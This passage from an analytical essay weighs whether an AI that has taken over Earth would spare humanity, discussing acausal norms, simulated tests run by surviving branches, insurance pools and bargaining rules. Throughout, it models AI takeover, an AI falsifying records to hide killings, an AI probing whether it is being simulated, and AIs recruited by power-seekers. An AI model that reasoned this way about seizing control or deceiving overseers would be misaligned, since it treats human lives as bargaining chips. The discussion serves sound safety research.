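One reader argued that a powerful civilization that had solved its alignment problem would have no reason to run these tests. The author replied that any group afraid of total defeat might promise to run them if it won, hoping to make a stronger enemy wonder whether it was being tested. But the reader had also pointed out that such a promise is weak evidence when people make it only to influence an AI.

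*The Hour I First Believed* suggests a more practical motive. A superintelligence looking for partners in other universes might simulate different kinds of agents to find out which would treat it well. This would explain why it runs such tests, but it would mostly want to know how an agent treats useful partners. It would need a further reason to care how the agent treats people who have nothing to offer.

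Matolcsi raised a harder question in the comments. An AI that suspects it is being tested also has to guess what the testers want. They might care about octopuses instead of humans, or they might be crystal people who hate seeing rocks broken. The author answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since a universe with 10^22 stars has plenty of room for them. Matolcsi replied that the room would soon run out if the AI defined "agent" more broadly or had to help beings that didn't yet exist. An AI that doubts logic itself can't be sure that its ordinary idea of an agent is the one that matters.

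The term p is a difference between two probabilities because, for every test that rewards kindness to humans, the AI can imagine one that rewards their removal. One reader of the older brother story proposed the reverse of its vow, in which an AI promises to murder every younger AI and every species that might build one. If the AI finds the opposite possibilities equally likely, they cancel, and even an enormous reward gives it no reason to spare anyone. The case for kindness therefore needs a reason to think that powerful beings reward it more often than they reward cruelty. The story's reason is that any agent that might turn out to be weak has an interest in a rule that protects the weak.

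### Who would check, and who would pay?

A stronger power that came to Earth could see whether people were still alive. If they were not, it would have to work out whether the AI had killed them or they had died out on their own, and the AI could have falsified the records. The vertical reciprocity post acknowledges that agents would lie about their strength and their past. It proposes remedies including investigation networks and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

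A civilization that could never visit would have to predict what the AI had done from a model of how it reasons. Soares argues that humans could easily be fooled by an AI made to look honest. A superintelligence would be harder to fool, but it would not have the AI's actual code.

Punishment also takes resources. A commenter on the older brother story pointed out that an AI that had conquered weaker species might have more resources than its punisher and could win the war. Even a punisher sure of winning would rather use those resources for its own goals. The older brother makes its vow to secure its own existence, but by the time it can carry out the vow, it already exists. It has to be the kind of agent that keeps commitments it no longer gains from.

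Adding a second rule, to punish anyone who fails to punish, doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to enforce that rule too. The reader of *Acausal normalcy* suggested that some beings might punish out of something like pride or honour, even when doing so leaves them worse off. That would end the regress, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs are unlikely to have that sort of motive.

Punishment would require much less sacrifice if the norm stopped protecting anyone who broke it. Medieval courts did this to outlaws, whom anybody could rob. A strong power would then gain from punishing an AI that had wiped out its makers, because it could take the AI's galaxies. It would also benefit from the norm as long as it worried about stronger powers. But this rule gives everyone a reason to declare their neighbours outlaws. Humans would be easy to accuse, given how they treat animals, and the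 AI could say that it was only enforcing the norm against them.

An AI might also try to discourage punishment by making clear that it would never respond to being punished. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* describes how this can go wrong when each side wants to commit before it knows what the other has decided, hoping the other will back down. If the AI commits to ignoring punishment and the stronger power commits to punishing anyway, people die and the AI loses its galaxies too.

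### How sure would the AI have to be?

Fear of a stronger power can save the people on Earth only if five things are true: the power exists, it will reach something the AI cares about, it can find out how the AI treated humans, it will treat the AI worse for having harmed them, and its norm covers creatures like us. If the AI gives each of these a 10% chance, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. With everything the AI wants at stake, a chance of one in a billion is enough reason to spare us, so this is 10,000 times more than needed. At 1% each, the chance is one in 10 billion, and the AI does better to clear the Earth.

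An AI that is unsure about these questions could therefore have good reason to leave people alone, even if it thinks the norm probably doesn't exist. This is the best reply to Soares's point about principled punishers. Such punishers can be rare if the AI only has to give up a billionth, but they must be more common than those who would punish mercy.

The norm does not make any of the five more likely. It gives people the same claim to their planet however weak they are, but whether the AI honours that claim depends on what it believes about powerful beings. If those beings want a rule that protects only agents strong enough to be useful, the AI can follow that rule and still kill everyone on Earth.

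## Who could pay for these particular humans, and could they afford it?

An AI that fears nobody might still leave people alone if someone offered it something in return. Whoever made the offer would have to care about the particular people living under that AI, since anyone who just wants more happy people can create them elsewhere with fewer resources. Humans in surviving branches are the obvious candidates, because some of them would have relatives, or other versions of themselves, among the defeated. Other species that kept control of their own AIs might also make an offer, as might aliens whom the AI meets as it spreads through space.

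### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's 2024 post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes how survivors could compensate an AI that spares humans. Suppose that humans in some branch build an AI that shares their values and go on to settle a large part of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to simulate societies on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations are so detailed that a young AI, just capable of taking over its world, can't tell them from reality. If no computer can run simulations this detailed, the survivors could set aside real planets, let life evolve there and watch.

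When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the survivors watch what it does next. To earn a reward, it has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it makes itself much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real. If it complies, the survivors reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it may use as it likes provided it tortures nobody. Otherwise they stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

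An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in such a simulation. If it wants paperclips, it stands to lose one planet by sparing people if its world is real and to gain ten if it isn't, so it may change its own code to prevent itself from harming them. It can then conquer the galaxies. As its world grows too large for anyone to have bothered simulating, it will become more confident that it was in the real one all along, but its code will still stop it from harming people.

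The scheme involves simulating a great many takeovers. Matolcsi would like the humans in them to be actors, or figures that behave like people but feel nothing. If neither is possible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. He would let even uncooperative AIs keep their server, partly because he thinks their creators owe it to them and partly so that the offer isn't a threat.

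Soares argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that people couldn't describe what they wanted precisely enough for such a bargain. "Do what is good" is a short phrase in English, but an AI would have to translate it into its own concepts, and many of the concepts that look similar are worthless to us. Matolcsi thinks this matters less here because he asks only that people be left alone. An AI that spent its training predicting what humans would reward should also be able to guess what these humans would reward.

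Matolcsi regards the scheme as acausal trade, not a trick, despite the word "bamboozle" in his title. The survivors give up planets they could have filled with people, and in return, AIs in branches the survivors can never reach let humans live. The AI on the real, conquered Earth receives no planets itself. It spares people because it reasons the same way as the simulated AIs, whose reward adds to the paperclips in reality as a whole.

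### Does the number of simulations matter?

Matolcsi originally wanted the survivors to run enough simulations that a young AI would think it was probably in one. Suppose half of all civilizations keep control of their AIs, and each of those civilizations simulates two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only these facts should be two-thirds sure that it is in a simulation.

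Soares replied that these numbers make no difference to an AI that cares about paperclips everywhere. Such an AI compares how many paperclips would exist if AIs like it spared people with how many would exist if they didn't. A million simulated AIs with ten planets each will make as many paperclips as one with ten million planets. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, agreed with Soares, and Matolcsi accepted the point for AIs that reason this way.

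A commenter compared the situation to Alice and Bob negotiating over a pie that Alice would almost certainly win in a fight. Bob can expect to negotiate for a share about equal to his chance of winning, and he won't get more by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Alice could also run her own simulations if she won, which is far more likely. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs inside them, and that an AI that valued all planets equally would have no reason to outbid people who offered ten planets for one. Greenblatt thought perhaps a hundred-millionth of the pie would be enough anyway.

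Matolcsi would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner. It might ignore an abstract argument about total paperclips but worry about the odds that someone is watching it.

### What the survivors could afford

The pie argument can be made exact. Take all the branches that share our history up to some date, and let p be the proportion of their measure in which humans kept control. AIs hold the rest, 1 − p. Let c be the fraction of a universe that an AI gives up by sparing people, and f the fraction of their resources that survivors spend on the AIs' goals. Weighted by measure, the survivors provide p × f and the AIs give up (1 − p) × c. The AIs gain from the trade if

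p × f > (1 − p) × c

which means that the survivors must spend more than c(1 − p)/p of what they have.

The table sets c at a billionth for a habitable Earth and a trillionth for uploads. The third column extends an illustration by Matolcsi in which the survivors divide the universe equally among everyone now alive. It shows how many of those eight billion people would have to give up their entire share to save the Earth.

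| Measure of surviving branches (p) | Share needed to save the Earth | People who give up everything | Share needed to save uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 billionth | 8 | 1 trillionth |
| One tenth | 9 billionths | 72 | 9 trillionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | About a millionth | About 8,000 | About a billionth |
| 1 in 1 million | About a thousandth | About 8 million | About a millionth |
| 1 in 1 billion | Practically everything | Practically everyone | About a thousandth |
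| 1 in 1 trillion | More than they have | Not enough people | Practically everything |

If the AI had to give up only the planet itself to spare people, an offer of ten planets for one would be enough as long as the surviving branches made up more than an eleventh of the total. Matolcsi says he made up the number ten and that survivors would adjust it once they knew how rare they were. The survivors would also have to compensate the AI for delay, which he thinks would take about a ten-millionth of their resources.

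So the survivors can be quite rare and still rescue everyone else. But one commenter pointed out that this kind of trade multiplies humanity's successes and can't replace them, because if no branch survives, nobody is left to trade.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares thinks the surviving branches could be much rarer than people's estimates of the risk suggest. Suppose someone thinks building a safe AI is equally likely to be easy enough for almost any civilization or far too hard for one like ours. She would give humanity an even chance. But if the task is too hard, nearly every branch with our recent history fails, and p might be one in a trillion. The people in a conquered world have some evidence that the task was too hard, because they lost.

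Soares imagines that survival would have required a series of quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds, so each event halves the measure of the survivors. After 75 halvings, they make up about one part in 4 × 10^22, and even if they traded away everything they had, they could get only one star for each lost world. Soares meant the 75 halvings as a threshold, not as an estimate of how unlucky we are.

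The threshold is much lower for a habitable Earth. Because of the delay involved, an AI would give up far more by sparing the Earth than by sparing an ordinary star. If sparing it takes a billionth of a universe, the survivors no longer have enough to offer after only 30 halvings, whereas they would have enough for uploads until about the fortieth.

Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is nearly that settled, even a few years ahead. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt computer chip production. Someone might persuade El Salvador's president to allow experiments with designer babies, and the experiments might work.

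Greenblatt tried to draw a lower limit from Soares's own career. Soares has spent years on AI safety, so he presumably thinks his existence reduces the risk at least slightly, perhaps by one part in ten billion. But his birth depended on a tiny accident a few decades ago. If one accident can change the odds by that much, then 75 of them should matter vastly more than Soares's threshold implies.

The argument doesn't establish that the survivors own enough to save these humans. If the branches where humanity survives have a total measure of one in ten billion, the survivors would need ten times everything they own to save the Earth, but only 1% of what they own to save uploads. Greenblatt admitted that surviving in so few branches would make trade difficult.

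Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely have been enough if they had begun fifty years ago, since they could have changed who was born. He guessed that more would be needed now if the Earth is as doomed as it looks to him, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument. He was surest of this for people who wait until they can hear the AI's factories approaching and then hope that other versions of themselves survived.

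### Close relatives and distant ones

Branches that split from ours shortly before the takeover would contain the same people, who would care most about us, but nearly all of those branches would also have lost. A larger share of the branches that split off long ago might have survived, but their inhabitants would have less reason to care about us in particular and far more lost worlds to rescue.

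Soares illustrates the second problem with dath ilan, a fictional Earth whose people are much better at this sort of thing. Suppose that one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan and survives, and the rest are lost. If the survivors spend a millionth of their resources on rescues, each lost world gets one part in 10^15 of a universe. At Soares's price that would buy nearly 40 million stars, but an AI would want a million times as much to leave the Earth habitable.

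Matolcsi would count as a potential payer any civilization similar enough to ours that his writing the proposal is evidence that someone there would write one too, and then carry it out. He sees no reason to exclude branches that split from ours as long as 200 years ago. Greenblatt added that people over fifty also exist in branches that split from ours 35 years ago. Those people would care about the other versions of themselves and of their children, perhaps at least a tenth as much as if no split had happened.

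They also disagreed about whether people here can take any credit for being rescued. Matolcsi thinks our luckier counterparts probably make the same decision we do about whether to pay after winning, so by deciding to pay, we partly save ourselves. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman from a burning building and says he would do that too if he were big and strong. Matolcsi thought the comparison was fair for dath ilan but not for payers who are genetic copies of people alive today, because the copies' decisions would be closely linked to ours.

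### Paying the right AI

Even generous survivors would have to work out what to offer, because they would not know which AI had killed their relatives. Soares pointed out that if 1% of lost branches contain AIs that want paperclips, another 1% may contain AIs that want giant gold obelisks.

Matolcsi's solution is for each surviving branch to use a quantum coin to pick at random one of the AIs that humans might have built. If the AIs in a millionth of the lost branches have a certain goal, about a millionth of the survivors will pick that goal and give resources to it. Each AI gets the same resources per lost world as it would if there were only one kind of AI, so the table still applies.

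Soares replied that the survivors would be choosing among AIs that merely seemed plausible, most of which might never have existed in any branch. He compared this to describing a gas that has spread out from the corner of a box. It is easy to write down a believable arrangement of its particles, but if you ran time backwards from that arrangement, the gas would almost never return to the corner. If the survivors' guesses were too broad by a factor of 2^50, only one payment in 2^50 would go to an AI that really existed. Soares thought even a mature superintelligence might do far worse than that.

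Matolcsi answered that an AI has the same trouble recognizing which worlds are real. It may learn that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes, but it can't tell whether those details are typical of real worlds or invented ones. They therefore shouldn't make it more confident that its own world is real.

Matolcsi and Soares couldn't persuade each other, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. Soares agreed, but while they were settling the terms, he conceded that his objection was wrong. Survivors could look in their own region for a real species that was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use it as their sample. Even if the survivors' guesses were broad, AIs would do better on average by accepting the offer, provided they couldn't tell which of them were simulated. Soares also accepted that the share of aliens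 who would pay under a contract, rather than on a whim, was "not vanishingly small".

### Competing offers

The AI may also receive competing offers. In one of Soares's examples, an AI in another lost branch offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI on Earth turns its last planet into staples. Matolcsi expects humans to win any auction for the Earth, because some of them would give a galaxy for it, while to most other bidders it is just another planet.

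But a rival doesn't have to want the Earth in particular to raise the rate humans must offer. If the AI can get two planets' worth of paperclips from a rival for every planet's worth of resources it gives up, it will want at least that rate from humans too. This would double the shares in the table. The survivors could easily manage that if they made up a tenth of the total, but at one part in a billion, they had nothing to spare even at the original rate.

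### An insurance pool

Help could also come from other species that kept control of their AIs. Greenblatt thinks species might rescue one another as part of an insurance scheme. In his example, three planets with intelligent life each independently face a 50% chance of AI takeover, and each would give as much as a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. If they agree that any winners will give resources to the AIs on the losing planets in exchange for sparing the people there, everyone survives unless all three lose, so each planet's chance of extinction falls from 50% to 12.5%. At most, a winner has to rescue both of the other planets, which takes about two billionths of a universe.

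A civilization that had already won would gain nothing by giving up resources for these humans. Greenblatt thinks it would do so anyway if it were updateless, because the agreement looked good before it knew whether it would win.

Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who asks healthy people to share the risk of cancer. Some of them might donate to his treatment, but they wouldn't call it insurance. Greenblatt replied that everyone would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before anyone started smoking. Soares thought a competent species would be suspicious of a contract that becomes void if you think about it too hard. He also thought it would have better uses for its insurance budget, such as insuring against the possibility that a few rogues among its own people had launched an AI too early. The species could work out exactly what that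 AI would have wanted.

The pool also fails if its members tend to lose together. If Greenblatt's three planets always shared the same fate, each would still have a 50% chance of extinction. Soares gives this possibility a lot of weight, because he suspects that building a safe AI may be possible for dath ilan but far too hard for any civilization like ours. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in a thousand civilizations that seem about as competent as ours would keep control. Those civilizations could then rescue the rest using about a millionth of their resources. He guessed that this kind of insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risk, and a 20% chance on Soares's.

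Some species might help out of kindness, without any agreement. Greenblatt's cautious guess was that species in control of their AIs hold 1% of reality and would spend a millionth of it on saving strangers. That is a hundred-millionth of reality, or ten times the amount needed for the Earth. Soares was willing to assume the 1% but doubted the millionth, because he expects most species to rescue their own relatives first. If they spent only a billionth on strangers, the total would be about a hundredth of the amount needed.

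Rescuers might also find it easier to recreate us themselves. Soares suggests that instead of trading with a distant AI, they could run simulations in which humans wake up safe after the disaster. That would please a rescuer who thought the copies were the same people, but everyone on Earth would still die. The AI could also save resources by tossing quantum coins and keeping people alive in only a tiny fraction of its branches.

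### Sale to aliens

In his 2022 post, Soares had already described a simpler form of rescue, which doesn't require anyone to predict reasoning across universes. If the AI has kept scans of people's brains, it could sell the scans to aliens it meets later, in return for resources it can immediately turn into paperclips. Soares thinks people who hope for rescue through trade should consider this possibility first, because the difficulties are easier to overlook in the acausal versions.

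He held to this after his concession. He argued that once the survivors are watching a real species from nearby, they gain nothing by hiding. They could hide and give the AI two stars if it had left one to its makers, or they could introduce themselves, buy the makers for one star and give them a second to live on. The result is the same, so he regards Matolcsi's scheme as a complicated way of selling people to local aliens.

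Matolcsi would still run some simulations of invented worlds. An AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens were within its reach, and if it was preserving people only to sell them, it would then have no reason to keep them. If it had seen evidence that civilizations also run these simulations as tests, it would still have a reason to spare people. He didn't consider this an important disagreement.

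If Matolcsi is right about how far away the nearest expanding aliens are, the AI won't meet them for at least about 50 million years, and until then the people would exist only as data. The AI wouldn't need to keep the Earth habitable, so the prospect of a sale gives it no reason to let anyone go on living there.

What happened next would depend on the buyers. Soares expects such a future to be strange, and not especially nice. Some aliens might give people a pleasant place to live, while others might want human minds for their own purposes and alter them to suit. He noticed that people who say they would rescue a doomed alien species rarely say they would first check whether those aliens would have done the same for them. He takes this as a sign that most rescuers would act from kindness or whim, and only some from obligation. He still thinks people should mostly expect simply to die.

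A sale like this would violate a norm of non-interference from the start, since nobody agreed to the scanning. Under a merged utility function, it might be the best outcome available if the buyers had weight in the merger and those who wanted the Earth left alone had too little to prevent it.

### Would the survivors keep their promise?

Matolcsi wrote his post partly so that a future AI could read it and see that some humans meant to pay. But they would have to pay after they had won, and he worries that a million years from now, with his friends safe and ten attractive planets in front of him, he might decide that the trade was a waste. He wrote the post partly to commit himself in advance.

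One reader said that nobody can do that today, because a person's promises now won't bind what they become. A child might vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, and the adult would ignore him. Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would keep the promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. The reader wasn't convinced, because money has diminishing returns for people today partly because they run out of good ways to use it, whereas someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives would care about every planet they gave up.

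Soares gave a similar reason in the comments on his post. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since people have more fun in company, and so the survivors would rather keep what they have. One commenter thought this was astronomically wrong, and would gladly take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including themselves and their loved ones, over a 1% chance of any outcome, however good, and a 99% chance of extinction. Even a small minority who felt this way could offer enough in trade for the Earth if surviving branches were fairly common.

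The AI doesn't have to be certain that the survivors would keep their promise. One commenter suggested that an AI with no idea whether they would keep it would put the chance at one half and still want the deal. The survivors would then have to offer twice as much, or a hundred times as much if the AI put the chance at 1%. Even then, they would need less than a millionth of their resources if they had a tenth of the measure, but about a tenth of their resources if they had a millionth of the measure.

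Another reader advised against any firm commitment because acausal trade may have dangers that nobody understands yet, and Matolcsi came to agree. He now promises to remember how frightening it was not to know whether humanity would win, and to support the scheme with a significant part of his own resources unless a serious objection turns up.

Soares doesn't think the best payers would need a promise. He imagines a competent civilization looking back through its history for moments when it could have gone wrong. It would pay the AIs in the branches where it did go wrong, because it would rather everyone lived and was slightly poorer than have some branches be rich while everyone in the others was dead.

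### Would the AI take the deal?

Greenblatt notes that sparing people requires the most from the AI during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilizations will do. If its early actions don't depend on what those civilizations decide, they have no reason to give it anything in return. He thinks a clear promise from humanity might help, but other branches or species would probably have to promise too.

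An AI could also be unpersuaded by the idea. Matolcsi takes this possibility seriously, since many politically shrewd people would never give up anything because of an argument about simulations.

Other AIs might be too easy to influence. In February 2026, Redwood Research asked in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* whether outsiders could influence an AI that mainly wants the kind of reward it got in training. They might try promising that it will be rewarded long afterward, perhaps by a superintelligent AI that judges how it behaved, or they might commit to simulating it, as Matolcsi proposes. An AI that cares about its own reward would care how many of its copies were in simulations, so the number of simulations that survivors ran would matter after all.

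However, Redwood Research observes that AIs could make such an offer too, and that the superintelligence handing out the rewards might not share the developers' aims. Promising rewards from a future superintelligence would also give the first AI a reason to interfere with how people built that superintelligence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs that pursue reward or continued deployment may be so easy to satisfy that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could recruit them.

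Matolcsi had hoped to get more from an AI that only wanted to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed the world over to a new AI that shared human values. If it only spared people, he would give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them needlessly, 25% at most. Greenblatt replied that others would make similar offers to the same AI, so humans would have to compete with them and couldn't expect a huge concession. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his plan would probably fail.

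### How likely is it that people survive?

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave rough estimates of what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. He expects about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

He thinks it is about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because someone would pay it. He sees a roughly 20% chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AI would have enough reason to spare them. The odds improve somewhat because the AI might have a stronger motive or be in no hurry to expand, so he concludes that industrial growth would cause extinction in about 15% of cases. The rest of the 25% comes from killing during the takeover, which payment would do little to prevent, and from AIs that actively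 want people dead.

These figures combine the AI's own kindness with payment from every source, so they don't show how much Greenblatt expects from surviving branches alone. A commenter on Matolcsi's post separately estimated about a 30% chance that a substantial part of humanity would survive through some kind of insurance scheme, if people had no easier way to survive.

Greenblatt has critics on both sides. He says he first wrote the notes to explain why he expected many more deaths, and a higher chance of extinction, than someone else did. A much gloomier reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would have even a small reason to keep people alive at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader put the chance that payment by surviving branches would provide such a reason at about 1%, because if we lose, humans probably also lose in nearly all the branches most like ours. For payment by aliens,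 the estimate was 5% to 10%. The reader thought kindness wouldn't be enough, because the aliens would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, in a way that a trillion happy beings somewhere else couldn't make up for.

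## Do the two predictions still differ if the norm is itself a product of bargaining?

Civilizations have to settle somehow whom a non-interference norm covers and what it forbids. If they settle this by bargaining, the powerful will have more say over the terms. The norm might then do no more for a defeated humanity than a merged utility function would, even though it has so far looked like an alternative to bargaining, a rule that protects people whether or not anyone offers something in return. Critch, by contrast, thinks nobody can bargain until some boundaries are in place.

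### Boundaries before bargaining

When Dai asked why civilizations wouldn't simply merge their utility functions, Critch answered that merging is risky. A civilization has to decide whether to merge at all, how far, and by what formula, since adding utilities and multiplying them give different results. It also has to guard against a "utility monster", a party that has rewritten itself to have hugely exaggerated preferences so that the merger will serve it first. Even if everyone likes the merged function, some civilizations might merge to overthrow it. Critch regards all of these as questions about boundaries.

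Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, had already made a related argument about bargaining in general. What happens during a negotiation can change what each party gets if it fails, though standard theories treat this "disagreement point" as fixed. For example, if someone threatens you during a business meeting, you might call the police instead of going home, and he might spend the night in a cell. Nash wrote about this problem in 1953. Critch argues that each party needs a safe place to walk away to. Norms such as "mind your own business" provide one by letting people go home and do as they like there.

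Critch determines what a party can fall back on by first asking whether it has a physical boundary strong enough to keep others out. If it doesn't, a social convention might protect it. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew their positions. A defeated humanity has only this last option, because its physical boundaries have failed and the AI has ignored any conventions that existed.

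The date of the disagreement point also matters. If it is the situation just before the takeover, people keep the Earth when bargaining fails, so any bargain has to leave them at least that well off. If it is the situation just after, the AI keeps everything when bargaining fails. Critch shows that bargainers need boundaries, but AIs that wanted to merge could meet that need by respecting only one another's.

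A commenter on the essay said that when parties can't strike a bargain within their existing boundaries, the conflict escalates and they look for another bargain along tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that fails, they escalate again. The commenter thought failed AI alignment would probably take this process to its extreme, with the AI ignoring all of humanity's boundaries. People who had lost the planet might try to hold on to their towns, and then to their own bodies, but they would need something to bargain with each time.

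### Adding and multiplying

Critch also cites Scott Garrabrant, who compares two ways of combining different parties' utilities. Adding them is like having no boundary between the parties, because it doesn't matter who gets what as long as the total goes up. Multiplying them is more like having a boundary, because if any party gets zero, the whole product is zero. Garrabrant would add within a group whose members are willing to be exploited for the sake of the total, and multiply between groups that aren't. Nash's rule is an example of multiplying, since it takes the product of each party's gain over its disagreement point.

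Multiplying helps the weak most. Suppose humanity and an AI are dividing a universe, both value it linearly, and neither gets anything without an agreement. Let x be humanity's share, and give its utility a weight w of one billionth. A weighted sum is highest when humanity gets nothing. If they multiply instead, the weights become exponents, and they

maximize x^w × (1 − x)^(1 − w)

The product of the utilities is highest when humanity's share, x, equals w. Humanity then gets a billionth of the universe, about what an AI gives up by leaving the Earth habitable. Multiplying utilities also stops utility monsters from gaining by exaggerating their preferences, because the choice of units doesn't affect the result.

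But if w is exactly zero, humanity drops out of the formula, and the AI takes the whole universe. Multiplying the utilities protects a civilization only if it has been admitted as a party to the bargain, though even the smallest weight is enough to get it something. The example also assumes that the AI has nothing without an agreement. An AI that has already won has everything without one, so Nash's rule would leave it with everything.

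Somebody also has to decide who counts as one party. If humanity and the AI are two equal parties in this example, each gets half. If each of eight billion people is a separate party, the AI gets only about one part in eight billion. If the AI then splits itself into eight trillion copies, each counted separately, people together get about a thousandth. Garrabrant thinks the right place to draw these boundaries depends on context. This supports Critch's view that boundaries come before bargaining, but it also means that whoever draws them largely decides the result, and after a takeover that would not be humans.

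A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* guessed that the partners to such norms would be everyone who honestly tries to work them out and follow them, and that anyone who tried to exploit them would automatically be expelled. An AI that had overthrown its makers might not qualify. Most of the people it had defeated might not qualify either, since they would never have heard of acausal norms, unless ordinary moral reflection counts as trying to work them out.

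### A norm as a shortcut

A norm might instead be an easier-to-apply substitute for a merged utility function. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's post, Gloor says that consulting a detailed merged function for every decision would take too much effort and give unreliable answers. He suggests following simple rules that approximate it. One such rule is to help other cooperators' value systems when you can help them a lot while giving up little, and to avoid hurting them when you would gain comparatively little.

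The second half of this rule is close to a non-interference norm. An AI that cleared the Earth would gain about a billionth of what it wants and badly hurt anyone who valued the people living there. On this view, civilizations leave one another alone because that is usually the best choice under the merged utility function, and following the norm saves them the calculation.

However, Gloor's rule protects the value systems of cooperators, so it helps the people on a conquered planet only if some cooperator values them. The reference entry *Acausal trade* adds that such trade works only when the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. Bargainers who wanted a rule only for trade would have no reason to extend it to people who have nothing to offer.

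They might cover such people anyway because a rule without exceptions is simpler. "Leave other civilizations alone" is easier to follow than "leave other civilizations alone unless they are useless to everyone you might trade with". An AI could also misapply the exception. Suppose each use gains the AI a billionth of a universe, but once in every ten million uses it mistakes a real trading partner for a useless one and costs that partner 1% of a universe. The gains and losses then cancel out. But an AI that has just conquered its makers can probably tell that they are powerless, so it might make this mistake much less often.

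Other shortcuts would do nothing for a defeated humanity. Gloor imagines two value systems, Straightforwardism, whose practical aims most cooperators share, and Complicatedism, whose supporters don't much care for those aims. If everyone just does what benefits the most value systems, Complicatedists may get nothing, or even lose, although the merged function counts each action as good. Someone who cares about the particular people on one conquered planet is in the same position as a Complicatedist. Gloor wants cooperators to look out for unusual chances to help neglected value systems, and to pick some rare ones at random to investigate. The AI ruling the Earth would be better placed than any other cooperator to help those who care about the Earth's people.

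The norm may also become less useful as a shortcut if a superintelligent AI gets better at working out what the merged utility function recommends for the Earth. People's survival would then depend on the function's weights again. The AI might still keep the norm if its partners couldn't check its calculations, since they could more easily trust an AI that left everyone alone than one that claimed to have found a justified exception.

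### Agreeing before anyone has won

Critch's veil of ignorance offers more hope to people who have nothing to bargain with. An updateless AI would choose its policy as if it might still turn out to be the loser. Gloor gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza. If one will be much hungrier and it could equally be either of them, both do better to agree beforehand that the hungrier one gets more than half. Likewise, a billionth of the universe would be worth an enormous amount to the people on a conquered Earth, and the AI would lose very little by giving it up.

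Whether such an agreement is worthwhile depends on how the parties value resources. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning a universe and can agree in advance that the winner will leave the loser a certain share. The table shows each party's expected utility under the agreement, both when utility is the square root of its share, so that returns diminish, and when utility equals its share.

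| Share left to the loser | Expected utility with diminishing returns | Expected utility with linear returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 billionth | 0.500016 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.547 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0.707 | 0.5 |

With diminishing returns, giving the loser even a billionth is excellent insurance, because the loser gains about 60,000 times as much utility as the winner gives up. With linear returns, neither party gains, because what it would receive after losing is worth exactly as much as what it would give up after winning. Any waste then leaves them worse off than with no agreement, and sparing the Earth is wasteful because the AI loses galaxies through delay while the people receive only one planet.

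If only the AI values resources linearly, humans could still offer it resources in return for protection. But this is the exchange between branches where humanity survived and AIs elsewhere, and it depends on humans having won in enough branches.

Diminishing returns are not enough to make the AI agree to share if it is nearly certain to win. With square-root utility, it would agree to leave the loser a billionth only if it thought its own chance of losing was more than about 1 in 60,000. Gloor warns that even small differences between the parties can break such an agreement. Someone who commits because she expects to benefit can't count on the others to commit, since they may not expect to benefit. He is also unsure that there is any real original position to go back to, and he doubts that people could keep to such an agreement once they knew they were on the losing end.

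An AI that wanted to reason this way would have to decide how far back to go. A commenter on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* hoped that a complete updateless theory would go "all the way back" to before agents knew which agent they were, but admitted that this could be crazy. The commenter quoted Paul Christiano, who thinks it is clear that people should commit to updateless reasoning from now on if they can, but is unsure how much of their existing knowledge they should set aside. They might go back a year, to before they knew what they valued, or even to before they knew basic arithmetic.

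An AI that sets aside only its knowledge of who won still knows that it wants paperclips. It would insure itself against a shortage of paperclips, and would protect people only as part of a trade. If it also sets aside its knowledge of what it wants, it has to consider that it might have been one of the people it defeated. That gives it a reason to protect them, but it has to choose a policy for many possible selves with conflicting goals, so it again has to choose the weights for a merged utility function. If nearly all of its possible selves are AIs, people might still get very little weight.

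An AI may not reason this way. Another commenter on Soares's post shared the intuition that a better decision theory might make agents more compassionate, but saw no reason to think an AI would need such a theory to take over the world. Once in charge and without rivals, it might never have a reason to adopt one. In that case, humans would have to work out the theory themselves and build AIs that followed it from the start. The first commenter thought an AI might become capable enough to find such a theory on its own, though humans have come close to being able to remake the world without one.

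An AI might also never have been uncertain about who would end up in control, as the agreement requires. People today don't know whether they will keep control, so they have an obvious interest in insurance. But by the time an AI has goals and can think about them, it may already know that it is far more capable than its makers. It would have to choose as if it had once been uncertain, and its victory gives it no new reason to do that.

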